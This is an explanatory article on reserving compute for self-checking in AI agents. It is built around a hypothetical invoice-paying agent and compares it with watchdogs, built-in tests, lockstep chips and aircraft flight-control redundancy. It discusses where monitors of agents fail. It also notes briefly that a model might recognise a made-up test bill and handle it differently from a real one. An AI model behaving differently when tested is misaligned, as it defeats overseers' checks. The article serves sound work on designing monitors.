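# Reserving Compute for Continuous Self-Checking in AI Agents

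## What self-checking is and what it means to reserve compute for it

A self-checking system is a computer system in which some part checks whether the rest still works. Engineers have built such parts into aircraft and cars for decades, including timers that reset a frozen processor and tests that equipment runs on itself at start-up. They often set aside processor time, or whole processors, for these checks. Reserved compute is capacity that the main task cannot use, even under heavy load. The same idea now comes up for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choose actions, carry them out through software tools and read the results. A monitor is anything that checks another system while that system runs, whether it is a circuit, a written rule or a second language model.

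### An agent that pays invoices

An AI agent might pay a company's invoices day and night. It reads a supplier's invoice, decides whether the company owes the money, sends the payment, reads the bank's reply and goes on to the next invoice.

In October 2026 Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a live pilot of something close to this. The pilot's agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through the suppliers' own web portals, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reports that they do so without human authentication. Interest is still limited. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) cites a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses in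 which 31% wanted their financial institution's AI to track bills and expenses, and 21% wanted it to pay them.

The obvious place for a check is between deciding and acting. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested language models on bookkeeping tasks. In one set-up, which copies the working constraints of the finance software company Ramp, the surrounding program validates the arguments of each tool call before it runs and blocks the call if the model has already made an identical one. Blocking identical calls would stop the invoice agent from sending the same payment command twice, but it would miss a bill that a supplier sends under two different numbers. Catching that duplicate takes a looser comparison across several fields. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists this kind of duplicate detection as a separate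 function from validating invoices and paying them.

A check can also come after the action. *VIGIL* (2025) gives the example of a reminder agent that says "Reminder set" before the server has confirmed the reminder. The invoice agent could likewise mark a bill as paid when the bank has rejected the transfer, and a check that reads the bank's record would find the mismatch. Other checks run in the background and are not tied to a single payment. For example, a nightly job might compare suppliers' statements with the company's books.

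What a check can catch depends on where it runs. *guardscope* (2026) measures controls on agents against a log from the operating system's kernel, which records nearly every action of the agent's processes but none of the content. A monitor at that level would record that the agent had contacted the bank, but not the amount of the payment. The amount would be available to a monitor inside the payment tool, but that monitor would miss any payment the agent made another way, such as by running a script.

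### Faults, errors and failures

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) presents a hypothetical case that closely matches the invoice agent. A company requires its procurement office to review large bills for professional services, and it lowers the threshold from $50,000 to $25,000. Nobody updates the written procedure that the agent follows. A consultancy then bills $45,000. The agent looks up the procedure, concludes that a bill under $50,000 needs no extra review, and then checks the vendor, the purchase order, the contract and the budget. All five tool calls succeed. Two of the records contain warnings, one of them that procurement approval is still pending, but the procedure does not mention those fields and the agent ignores them. The payment goes out, and an internal audit later finds the problem.

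Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In this example, the outdated threshold is the fault, the agent's conclusion that no review is needed is the error, and the unreviewed payment is the failure.

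The distinction is useful because a fault can stay dormant for a long time. The stale procedure handles a consultancy bill for $10,000 or $60,000 correctly, since either threshold gives the same result, and goes wrong only when a bill falls between $25,000 and $50,000. A background check that compares procedures with current policy could find the fault before any such bill arrives. A check before payment has to find the error, and a later audit can find only the failure.

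Faults also differ in whether they repeat. A worn-out memory chip might cause a random fault by flipping one bit of the number 4,500, turning it into 12,692. A second server handling the same bill would almost certainly still hold 4,500, so comparing the two would reveal the error. The outdated threshold is a systematic fault. A second server would follow the same procedure and produce the same result, so a comparison would not reveal it. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for computers in general. Identical channels are suitable against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Design faults that recur under the same conditions require channels that different people have designed and built separately.

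Language models fit this division only roughly. A habit learned in training is systematic, since every copy of the model has it, but the same model can also give different answers to the same task on different runs. Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on each of 160 accounting tasks, selected partly because frontier models did badly on them. Muse-Spark-1.1 produced a fully correct answer at least once on 21.5% of the tasks, but no model did so in all eight runs on more than 2.6%. So on roughly a fifth of the tasks, Muse-Spark-1.1's outcome depended on the run, and a second run could at least reveal a disagreement. Nearly all its runs on the remaining tasks fell short, though not necessarily in the same way. Duplication should help catch mistakes that occur only on some runs. When every run fails, how much it helps depends on how similar the wrong answers are.

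### How to measure a check

Five quantities describe most of what a check does and costs. The figures for the invoice agent are invented.

| Term | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of faults or bad actions that a check catches | Of 1,000 invoices, 10 are bad and the check stops 9: 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound behaviour that a check wrongly flags | It also stops 20 of the 990 good invoices: about 2% |
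| Detection latency | Time from a fault or bad action to its detection | A bad payment leaves on Monday and the books reveal it on Friday: four days |
| Overhead | Compute, delay or money that checking adds, as a share of what the unchecked system would use | The check uses one unit of compute for every three the agent uses: 33% |
| Safe state | A condition in which the system does no harm | The agent sends nothing and leaves every bill in the queue |

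Bad invoices are rare in this example, so even with a 2% false alarm rate, a clerk who reviews the 29 stopped invoices will find nothing wrong with 20 of them. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since a check that never stopped anything would be right on 990 invoices out of 1,000. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes an invoice-screening task, therefore scores the share of bad invoices caught separately from overall accuracy and treats a missed bad invoice as the costly mistake.

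Improving one of the two rates usually worsens the other. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that process tables of data, which raises a warning when a step drops 30% of the rows. A lower threshold would catch more accidental deletions but also flag more steps that summarise data legitimately. The developers chose 30% after trying 30 tasks, which is a small sample for setting a threshold that a company might leave unchanged for years.

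The detection rate applies only to actions that reach the check. Traffic coverage is the share of an agent's work that reaches any monitor. If the check covers 80% of payments and catches 90% of the bad ones among them, it catches 72% of all bad payments, assuming bad payments are equally common among the payments it doesn't cover. They may be more common there, in which case the check catches a smaller share.

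Hardware engineers use a measure similar to the detection rate, called diagnostic coverage. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. To compute it, an engineer needs to know how the element fails and how often. Decades of testing supply much of that information for chips, but there is no comparable list of failures for an agent that reads free-form bills, and a detection rate measured on one collection of bad invoices may be a poor guide to the rate on the next.

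### Stopping safely and keeping going

Halting makes a system safe only where a halt does little harm. For most of its work, the invoice agent can stop when a check fires, and the worst result is usually a late fee. A flight-control computer cannot safely stop in mid-air if the aircraft depends on it. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-halt if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting, and fail-safe if its failures are all minor.

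The difference affects how much compute a designer has to reserve. To stop, a system only needs to detect that something is wrong, and a mismatch between two processors' outputs is enough for that. To keep running, it also needs a correct result, which generally requires more spare equipment.

Even pausing an invoice agent takes some design. If the agent halts after the bank has accepted a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same bill again on restart. The safe state has to include a record of what was in progress, and someone has to notice the pause before the agent misses a hard deadline, such as one for a tax bill.

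### Reserved and best-effort checking

Best-effort checking uses whatever capacity the main task leaves over. On a quiet night it can look exactly like reserved checking.

Suppose the company has 100 units of compute an hour and 60 invoices arrive each hour. The agent uses one unit to process each invoice and a third of a unit to check it, so processing takes 60 units, checking takes 20, and 20 are left unused. At the end of the quarter, the workload doubles to 120 invoices an hour. Processing and checking all of them would now take 160 units.

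Under a best-effort arrangement, the agent uses all 100 units and pays 100 invoices an hour without checking any of them. If the company has instead reserved 25 units for checking, the agent uses the remaining 75 to pay 75 invoices an hour, and the reserved units are just enough to check every one. The other 45 invoices wait. When load is high, the reservation delays some payments so that none go out unchecked.

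The drawback of the reserve is that 5 of its 25 units sit idle on quiet nights. The reserve also needs a rule that the agent sends no payment until the check on it has finished. Without that rule, an agent with too small a reserve would send payments faster than its monitor could check them.

Avižienis and colleagues note that some faults appear only when the load on a system exceeds a certain level, for example because timing becomes marginal. Best-effort checking, which is cut back as load rises, is therefore weakest when those faults are most likely. Human review has the same weakness. Companies rely heavily on people reading agents' logs, and according to Zhao and colleagues the gap between a failure and its repair widens as the number of interactions grows.

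An agent that checks its own work inside its own loop is usually in the best-effort position too, even on a server with spare capacity. Benchek and colleagues gave each model an allowance of 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 500 steps per task, which had to cover both the work and any rereading of it. When they capped spending instead, Claude-Fable-5 met 11.8% of the grading criteria on a budget of one dollar per task and 55.2% on fifty dollars. Those scores do not separate checking from everything else the model did, but a model without enough budget to finish a task has little left for checking it.

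### Three arrangements that share a name

Avižienis and colleagues define a self-checking component as one that contains both the processing and the means to detect errors in it as it runs. "Self" refers to the whole component, so the circuit that checks may be separate from the circuit that computes. People use the term more loosely for AI agents, applying it to arrangements that vary widely in which errors they can catch.

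In the simplest form of self-checking, the same model rereads its work. For the $45,000 bill, the model reviews its reasoning with the old procedure still in its context, confirms that 45,000 is less than 50,000, and approves the bill. This check might catch an arithmetic error, but as *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* notes, a model that both does the work and judges it "cannot detect failures it does not recognize as failures".

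The company could also give the bill to a second copy of the model. That copy has not committed to an answer, and if it starts from the purchase order, it may find that procurement approval is pending. But it has the same training, and if it opens the same procedure, it gets the same wrong threshold.

Or the company could use a different monitor, such as a rule in the payment system that refuses any bill whose purchase order lacks procurement approval. That rule stops the $45,000 payment without any judgement about thresholds, and it takes little compute. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, reports that having a second language model judge every step costs more than running the agent, whereas simple statistical monitors take microseconds per step.

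A different monitor can still share the agent's fault. If an engineer had copied the $50,000 limit from the old procedure into the payment system, the system would have passed the bill too. Using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. On one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol and Muse-Spark-1.1, which come from different companies, both posted an incorrect cost variance that they had taken from the same source. Engineers use the term common-mode failure for several components failing together from a shared cause, which can be a document as well as a piece of hardware.

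Finance departments have long had a similar concern, so the clerk who enters a bill does not also approve it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing and payments can put those separate controls under a single identity.

### What an agent lacks

Much of the engineering of self-checking starts from cases like a processor adding two numbers, where a designer can write down the right answer in advance. Whether the company should pay a given bill depends instead on a contract, on whether the consultants did the work, and on a policy that changed in October.

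Parts of it do have exact answers. The bank details either match the supplier's record or they do not, and a rule can check that as reliably as a circuit checks a sum. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) surveys monitors of this type for language models, which test outputs against stated constraints because they cannot access the model's full reasoning. Such monitors cannot check a constraint that nobody has stated. In the invoice task of *AppSci-Bench*, the materials deliberately omit the rule for flagging a bill, and whoever builds the screening agent has to ask the client for it. Dubey found a similar limit in monitors that watched only the agent's own behaviour. They could not deal with values that were plausible but wrong, which needed some outside reference.

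A complete rulebook would not settle the matter either, because a written specification can itself be faulty, and Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is meant to do. The agent with the $50,000 threshold followed its instructions perfectly. The methods used in aircraft and cars may have succeeded partly because correct output was precisely specified, or because parts wear out at random and at known rates. Each lesson from those fields may therefore be less useful for an agent that has neither advantage.

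## Watchdogs, built-in tests and duplicated processors

The simplest check on a computer confirms only that its program is still running. It uses almost no resources, but it does not detect a program that runs on schedule while producing nonsense. Engineers therefore add tests with known answers and, where the stakes justify the expense, a second processor that repeats the work of the first.

### Watchdog timers

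A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reset unless the software restarts it before it runs out. An engine controller's main loop might read the accelerator pedal, work out how far to open the throttle and move it, all in 20 ms. At the end of each pass, the loop restarts a 100 ms watchdog. If the program hangs while waiting for a sensor, the watchdog runs out within 100 ms and resets the processor or closes the throttle. Some designs put two timers in sequence. When the first runs out, the computer records what the program was doing, and the second forces a reset even if that recording fails.

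The timer should have its own clock, because a watchdog that shares the processor's clock stops when that clock stops. If a separate routine restarts the timer, the main loop can stop while the routine keeps restarting it. Expert witnesses alleged this weakness in Toyota's throttle software. A simple watchdog also misses a loop that runs too fast. If a corrupted instruction makes the program skip the pedal reading and repeat the loop every 2 ms, the timer never comes near zero.

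A windowed watchdog also treats an early restart as a fault. For this controller, it might accept a restart only between 15 and 25 ms after the previous one, which would expose the 2 ms loop immediately. It still can't detect a program that runs on schedule but uses bad data. If the pedal sensor sticks at 80%, the loop opens the throttle wide every 20 ms and restarts the watchdog on time.

A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a number that changes each time, and the software has to put that number through a set calculation and return the result within the time window. Designers often spread the calculation over several steps of the program, so that the answer is right only if every step has run in order. A program stuck in a loop that repeats one pulse fails this test, and a processor that can no longer add usually fails it too. The E-Gas design for engine controllers uses this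 type of watchdog, but the test calculation is unrelated to the throttle. A controller with the wrong throttle formula, or with a defect in an instruction that the test never uses, can therefore keep returning right answers indefinitely.

*Specification of Health Monitoring* (2019), from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, requires support for all three types. It also describes a finer check on timing, in which programmers mark checkpoints in the code and monitoring software tests how often the program reaches them, how long it takes between two of them and whether it reaches them in the right order. Monitors can pass their results along a chain, with the first inside the monitored program and the last on a remote machine. The controller with the stuck pedal would pass all of these timing checks, wherever they ran, because it reaches every checkpoint on time.

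### Built-in tests and their false alarms

A watchdog works better if the software restarts it only after the computer has passed some built-in tests. Each test has a known right answer. To test memory, for instance, the computer writes a pattern of ones and zeros and reads it back. To test a sensor input, it feeds in a known voltage and compares the reading with that voltage.

At start-up nothing else is running, so the computer can overwrite its whole memory and exercise every output. That test cannot detect a part that fails an hour later. Background tests run during operation, but they have to work in small pieces and restore whatever they change, so a full pass can take a long time. On the ground, a technician can also request a test that moves a control surface through its full range, which would be dangerous in flight.

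Airlines have decades of data on reported faults. When a built-in test or a pilot reports one, a technician removes the suspect unit and sends it to a workshop, which often finds nothing wrong with it. *Analysis of False Alarms During System Design* (Simpson and Sheppard, 1992) cited rates of 40% or more for some systems. *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) gives 30 to 50% as the range that most avionics engineers accept, and up to 60% for some naval equipment.

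British Airways counted more carefully and got lower figures. It had suspected that a third of its unscheduled removals were unnecessary, but Khan and colleagues report that its 1992 data confirmed this for 13.8% of all unscheduled removals and 26.6% of avionics removals. The unnecessary removals still cost £17.6 million a year. More recently, Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* used automated text analysis and classed 23.7% of a set of maintenance work orders as no fault found.

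These are shares of removals, not false alarm rates, and some of the units that passed in the workshop were faulty. Avionics Magazine's *Avoiding NFF* (2005) quotes Kirk Weber of Collins Aviation Services, who found no fault in about 35% of incoming units. He attributed up to two thirds of those to airlines pulling the wrong unit. In the rest, the fault was intermittent or the workshop's test had missed it. By his figures, up to about 23% of incoming units were healthy and at least about 12% were faulty units that passed.

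Most of the causes are mundane. Delta's pilots reported failures of a data-link unit when a ground station was down. A flight computer can report a fault that is actually in another box, and technicians short of time may replace both. Some faults appear only with vibration, heat or two hours in the air, which a workshop bench doesn't reproduce. Ungar, writing on electronics testing, points out that some faults never reach the workshop because a reboot clears them and nobody sends the unit in. A watchdog that silently resets a computer can hide faults in the same way unless it counts the resets.

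Engineers can reduce false alarms by widening a test's tolerance or by requiring several failures in a row before reporting a fault. Simpson and Sheppard warn that both changes also make the test miss real faults. They prefer to compare the result with those of other tests relevant to the same part. A high false alarm rate is also risky, because crews learn to ignore warnings, including some real ones.

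A check can also give a false alarm because nobody updated it. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, describes the uncrewed test flight of the lunar module in January 1968. Code monitored the descent engine and shut it down if thrust had not built up after a set delay. Shortly before launch, engineers decided to let fuel into the engine's pipework only at ignition because they were worried about a leaky valve. The fuel now had further to travel, so thrust built up slowly and the monitor shut down a working engine after a few seconds. The programmers could easily have changed the delay, but nobody had told them about the valve.

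### Lockstep processors and diagnostic coverage

Built-in tests run at intervals, so they can miss a fault that appears and disappears between two runs. Lockstep can catch such faults because two processor cores receive the same inputs and execute the same instructions, while a comparison circuit checks their outputs on every clock cycle. Any difference triggers a reset or a safe state. Chip designers often run one core a few cycles behind the other, so that a voltage spike hits them at different points in the program and is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. A system that has to keep running needs a third core so that the circuit can take a majority vote.

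Duplicating a block more than doubles its silicon area and energy use, because the comparison circuit comes on top of the copy, according to Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. Designers usually protect memory with error-correcting codes instead, so the whole chip does not double in size. Another method has much less overhead. It stores test patterns and their expected responses in flash memory, and applies the patterns to one part of the chip while the others keep working. Mitra and colleagues cite an overhead of about 1% in area, 1% in power and 3% in speed. Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have all built versions of it.

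ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sorts such techniques into three bands by diagnostic coverage, the hardware equivalent of the detection rate.

| Band | Coverage | Failures left undetected out of 1,000 | Techniques the standard places here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 400 | Watchdog with its own clock but no window |
| Medium | 90% | 100 | Watchdog with its own clock and a window |
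| High | 99% | 10 | Timing and order checks combined; lockstep cores |

Going from 90 to 99% removes nine tenths of the failures that remain. All the percentages refer to failures of the hardware the technique covers, not to systematic faults such as a wrong throttle formula.

Even for hardware, a coverage figure depends on assumptions about how chips break. Manufacturers generate test patterns for idealised faults, such as a wire stuck at zero, and count how many of these faults the patterns would detect. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one large class of defects, idealised faults cannot explain why the tests caught more than 90% of the bad chips they detected. The tests caught those chips largely by luck, so the coverage figure is a poor basis for predicting how many others they missed.

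### Reserving time for the monitor

ARINC 653, an aviation standard for running several applications on one processor, reserves processor time for each application. Before flight, engineers divide a repeating period, called the major frame, into fixed windows and assign each window to one partition, which holds one application with its own memory. When a window ends, the operating system suspends that partition, even if its application hasn't finished, and starts the next. An application caught in an endless loop can therefore use up only its own windows. Chen (2008), in *Requirements and concepts for future automotive electronic architectures*, proposed similar time partitions for cars, as part of a set of designs tested by injecting faults into a steer-by-wire rig.

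Suppose the frame lasts 100 ms and a monitor runs for the first 10 ms. The monitor uses 10% of the processor's time, whether or not anything is wrong. A fault that appears just after the monitor's check goes undetected until the same check in the next frame, about 100 ms later. The average delay is about 50 ms. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly three metres in 100 ms, so the designer has to know how long the vehicle can tolerate a wrong output.

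A 5 ms slot every 50 ms would also use 10% of processor time and would halve the delay, but many checks don't fit into 5 ms. A memory test that needs 200 ms of processor time takes twenty of the original 10 ms slots, so a fault could go undetected for about two seconds. If engineers reduce false alarms by requiring three failed checks in a row, a 100 ms delay becomes 300 ms. The monitor may also miss short faults altogether. If it takes one reading per 100 ms frame, a fault that lasts 30 ms has only a 30% chance of being present during the reading.

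The monitor's partition still shares a processor and an operating system with everything it monitors. If the processor stops, the monitor stops too, and only a watchdog with its own clock can respond.

### The Apollo 11 alarms

Eyles, who helped write the landing software for Apollo 11, disliked fixed time slices because programmers had to cut computations into arbitrary pieces, and the system broke down as soon as one function overran its slice. The lunar module's computer instead always ran the most important job waiting and put less important ones aside until there was time.

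The programmers tried to leave some of the computer's time free in case something they didn't know about used it up. According to Eyles, this margin was over 15% early in the powered descent. It fell to perhaps 13% once the landing radar locked on to the surface, because the computer then had to convert the radar's readings. When Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display to compare two altitude estimates, the margin fell to 10% or less.

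Meanwhile, a fault in the electrical interface to another radar, meant for the later rendezvous in orbit, was sending the computer meaningless pulses. They arrived at up to 6,400 a second for each of two antenna angles, and each took 11.7 microseconds to count, so counting them could take about 15% of the computer's time. The engineers assumed a drain of 13%, which matched what they observed. The computer had a margin of only 10%, so it had more work than it could finish.

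The main guidance job started again every two seconds. Now each run was still unfinished when the next began, and each unfinished run kept its working memory. There was room for eight jobs, of which five could do the longer vector calculations. When that room ran out, the software raised an alarm, numbered 1201 or 1202, and restarted itself. A year earlier, NASA had asked for programs that could recover from the computer being switched off and on during a landing, so the vital jobs saved their progress at marked points. The restart resumed the latest guidance run from its last saved point and discarded the older ones. It also discarded jobs not marked as vital, including Aldrin's display.

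Dropping optional work was enough after the first two alarms. In the next phase of the descent, the essential work alone left a margin of less than 10%, so a restart had nothing optional to drop, and three more alarms came within 40 seconds. The alarms stopped after Neil Armstrong switched to a semi-manual mode that needed less computing. He said later that clearing them had kept the crew from studying the landing site.

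The margin was best-effort capacity that nobody had reserved, and an optional display used some of it up. The landing succeeded because people had decided in advance which jobs the computer could drop. Eyles thinks a system of fixed time slices would have failed, though his objection applies less to ARINC 653, which confines an overrun to one partition and lets jobs compete by priority inside it. Even under ARINC 653, a reserved window doesn't guarantee how much computing gets done. The stray pulses took memory cycles from whatever was running, so a 10 ms monitor slot on the lander's computer would have delivered less than 9 ms of computing.

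### Faulty processors beneath AI models

The computers that run AI models need the same checks. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result with no crash or error message. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, tested hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook and found hundreds of processors with the problem. By 2025, Meta and Google had arrived at similar rates. Meta (2025) reports about one silent fault per thousand devices. At Google, Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, and that about 1,000 of those 5,000 miscalculate silently. The industry expects at most 500 defective chips per million to pass the tests.

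Google runs tests with known answers on its machines before and after they enter service. For one widely used type of server, a few days of testing before any real work found 12% of the defective machines Google eventually identified, and tests during service found another 29%. Some of the tests during service were best-effort checks that ran in spare cycles when load was low, and others required Google to take the machine out of use. Crashes and other suspicious events revealed another 49% of the defective machines, and checks that programmers had written into critical services revealed the last 10%.

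Crash records can identify faulty processor cores fairly well. Google suspects a core if, within 30 days, it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with five or more crashes in at least three different functions. This helps distinguish faulty cores from software bugs, which tend to crash the same function on many cores. Further testing showed that over 70% of the suspected cores silently miscalculated, under 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained uncertain.

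But Google has the same problem as the airlines when it returns chips to their makers for analysis. The makers found no fault in 36% of the chips, often because they could not recreate the conditions in Google's data centres.

Meta's tests differ mainly in how often they run. Its Fleetscanner programme tests machines during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work and covers the fleet in days. A third system, Hardware Sentinel, looks for patterns in software errors instead of running tests. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. Like Google's figures, this suggests that operators need to check real work as well as run known-answer tests.

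Training a large model makes the problem worse, because thousands of chips combine their results at every step. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and at one fault per thousand, about 16 would have been defective. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of that training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two when training Gemini. These figures cover only the events that somebody noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that the most damaging corruption goes uncounted, since a permanent fault can distort a model without visibly affecting its training error.

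Several of the defences resemble older techniques. Meta runs a model with known behaviour for a few training steps and looks for impossible values, which is a kind of built-in test. This test can miss faults because it checks only the numbers in that run, and many silent faults appear only with certain data. Meta also describes repeating randomly chosen steps on spare machines and comparing the results, a form of lockstep that checks only a sample of the work. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a lightweight check on each update to the model, followed by recomputing the latest step if the update looks harmful. However, the size of an error is an imperfect guide to its harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

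Sampling uses little compute but can be very slow to find defective chips. Google inserted checks into thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective AI chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 1,100 hours. At that rate, a monitor that checked 1% of the chip's work would catch one wrong output in roughly twelve years. Mitra and colleagues recommend sampling as a way to find defective chips eventually with little compute, because the defects are permanent. The median defective chip could go out of service before sampling catches it, though half the defective chips err more often.

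Such checks are beginning to become available to people who build agents. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an audit of biomedical research agents, comes with a public tool called Aritheia that checks for numerical anomalies on Nvidia GPUs. Each GPU runs and evaluates its own checks, which makes the tool simple to deploy but means that a defective chip evaluates its own results.

### Heartbeats and known answers for agents

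An AI agent's counterpart to a simple watchdog is a heartbeat, a signal that its program sends every minute or so. The heartbeat stops if the invoice agent crashes or stalls while waiting for the bank, but it continues as normal if the agent approves the $45,000 consultancy bill under the outdated procedure. A window would help a little, since an agent that usually spends a minute on each invoice and suddenly finishes thirty a minute has probably skipped something. The window would have to be wide, because a language model's running time varies far more than a control loop's. Checkpoints are easier to carry over. The payment system could refuse any payment unless the agent had already opened the purchase order and the contract. But the agent in the case that Zhao and colleagues describe would have passed this check, because it made all the lookups its procedure called for.

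Test cases with known answers are the closest equivalent to a built-in test. Each night the company could give the agent a made-up $45,000 bill, with the payment tool connected to a dummy bank, and check that the agent holds it for review. This would have exposed the old threshold, provided whoever wrote the expected answer used the current policy. Unlike a memory chip, however, a model may detect that a bill is made up and handle it differently from a real one.

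Passing a test once is weak evidence when the same model can answer differently on different runs. If the agent mishandles a certain kind of invoice 5% of the time, one test has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and 59 independent tests raise that chance to 95%. At 60 invoices an hour, the agent handles 1,440 a day. Running 59 tests a night for one kind of invoice would add about 4% to its work, and testing ten kinds as thoroughly would add 41%.

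## Separate monitors that check a controller's output

A computer can pass a known-answer test and still send a wrong command to a rudder or a bank. Aircraft and car makers therefore often add a second unit that checks the computer's output during operation and can block it. How much the second unit catches depends largely on what it shares with the computer.

### Command and monitor channels at Airbus

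In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers and electrical signals replace the cables between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Each flight-control computer on an Airbus has a command channel that calculates how far to move a surface and a monitor channel that checks the command channel. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the channels as two independent computers placed side by side only to make maintenance easier. Each channel has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits and power supply. If their results differ significantly, relays disconnect the computer's outputs. The monitor channel also switches off a valve on the actuator, the device that moves the surface, so that the actuator stops following the command.

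The aircraft keeps flying because another computer takes over almost instantly. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch and one is enough. Three would have met the safety target, but airlines want to be able to take off with one computer broken, so Airbus fitted a fourth. The standby computers stay switched on, which helps reveal dormant faults before one of them has to take over.

The two channels have basically the same hardware design but run different software. A coding mistake in one should therefore cause a disagreement, but a design fault in the processor could affect both. To guard against processor faults, Airbus installs two types of computer. On the A380, the primary computers use PowerPC chips and the secondary computers use SHARC chips. The two types also have different functional specifications and code-generation tools. Different companies design and supply them,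 according to lecture slides by Sommerville (2004). Traverse and colleagues consider the secondary computer more robust because it leaves out functions such as flight envelope protection, which keeps the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

Keeping the two types different has become harder because fewer companies now make electronic components. Two design teams that choose parts independently will probably pick some of the same ones, so Airbus now has the teams agree to choose different parts.

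Traverse and colleagues give two cases from airline service in which the second type of computer helped. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, and both of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons shut down in the heat because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the temperatures it was specified for. On an A340 flight, an odd failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both problems were in hardware, so the cases support using different hardware but are little evidence for the value of different software. They are also only two cases from a fleet that had flown more than 40 million hours.

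Separate channels offer less protection against bad data that reaches both of them, as the passengers of Qantas Flight 72 discovered in 2008.

### Nine lanes and one program at Boeing

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, and each contains three processors, which Boeing calls lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same commands. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how one lane in each computer sends out the results while the other two compare those results with their own. If one lane disagrees with the other two, they mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and passes on the middle value.

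The computers treat sensors the same way. If three altimeters read 198, 203 and 500 feet, the computers use 203, and the faulty reading has no effect. If one altimeter has already failed and the remaining two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both, because they cannot determine which is right.

This arrangement uses nine times the processing that a single lane would need. Much of the extra processing serves to keep the aircraft available. A 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two lanes out of order, as long as they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer out. Yeh (1998) notes in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* that Boeing also provided three sets of electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths, since three computers on one power supply would all stop if it failed.

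The nine lanes, which Bartley calls identical, perform the same calculations but do not all use the same chips. Palin, writing from an address at the supplier GEC, said in an online discussion that the program is written in Ada and compiled for three different processors with three different compilers, the tools that translate source code into a processor's instructions. A design fault in one make of processor, or a bug in one compiler, should therefore affect only one lane in each computer, and the other two would outvote it.

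Boeing had planned to go further by having three teams at GEC write separate programs. Pilgrim, an engineer at BAE Systems, recalled that the languages would have been Ada, C and PL/M. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) cites a source close to GEC who said the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification. These requests slowed the work until Boeing settled for one team and one program. Ward (1996) recalled a different explanation from a magazine article, that experts needed to work together, but did not believe it. According to the article, the other two teams stopped after 18 months and became testers of the Ada program.

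The two accounts are second-hand but compatible. If three teams had asked the same people at Boeing their questions, a wrong answer could have affected all three programs, so the teams would have lost some of their independence anyway. Moving two teams to testing gave up the remaining independence so that more people could look for faults in one program. Some European software specialists disagreed and called for a review before the aircraft carried passengers.

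| | Airbus command and monitor channels | Airbus primary and secondary computers | Boeing 777 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Same design | Different | Different |
| Program | Different | Different | Same source, different compilers |
| Functional requirements | Largely shared | Different, with a simpler secondary | Shared |
| Supplier | Shared | Different | Shared |

Voting cannot catch a mistake that every lane shares, as one early fault showed. The flight computers compared the rudder's measured position with the position they had commanded, and shut down rudder control if the two differed too much. On several test flights the rudder appeared to move about 2 degrees too far, and the computers shut down a rudder that was working. Every lane had run the same check with the same limit. According to The Seattle Times, the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex.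 Boeing widened the limit, which increased the risk of missing real errors. Airbus has had similar trouble. Traverse and colleagues say that it was difficult to tune all the monitors, and that a "talkative" one is a burden on airlines.

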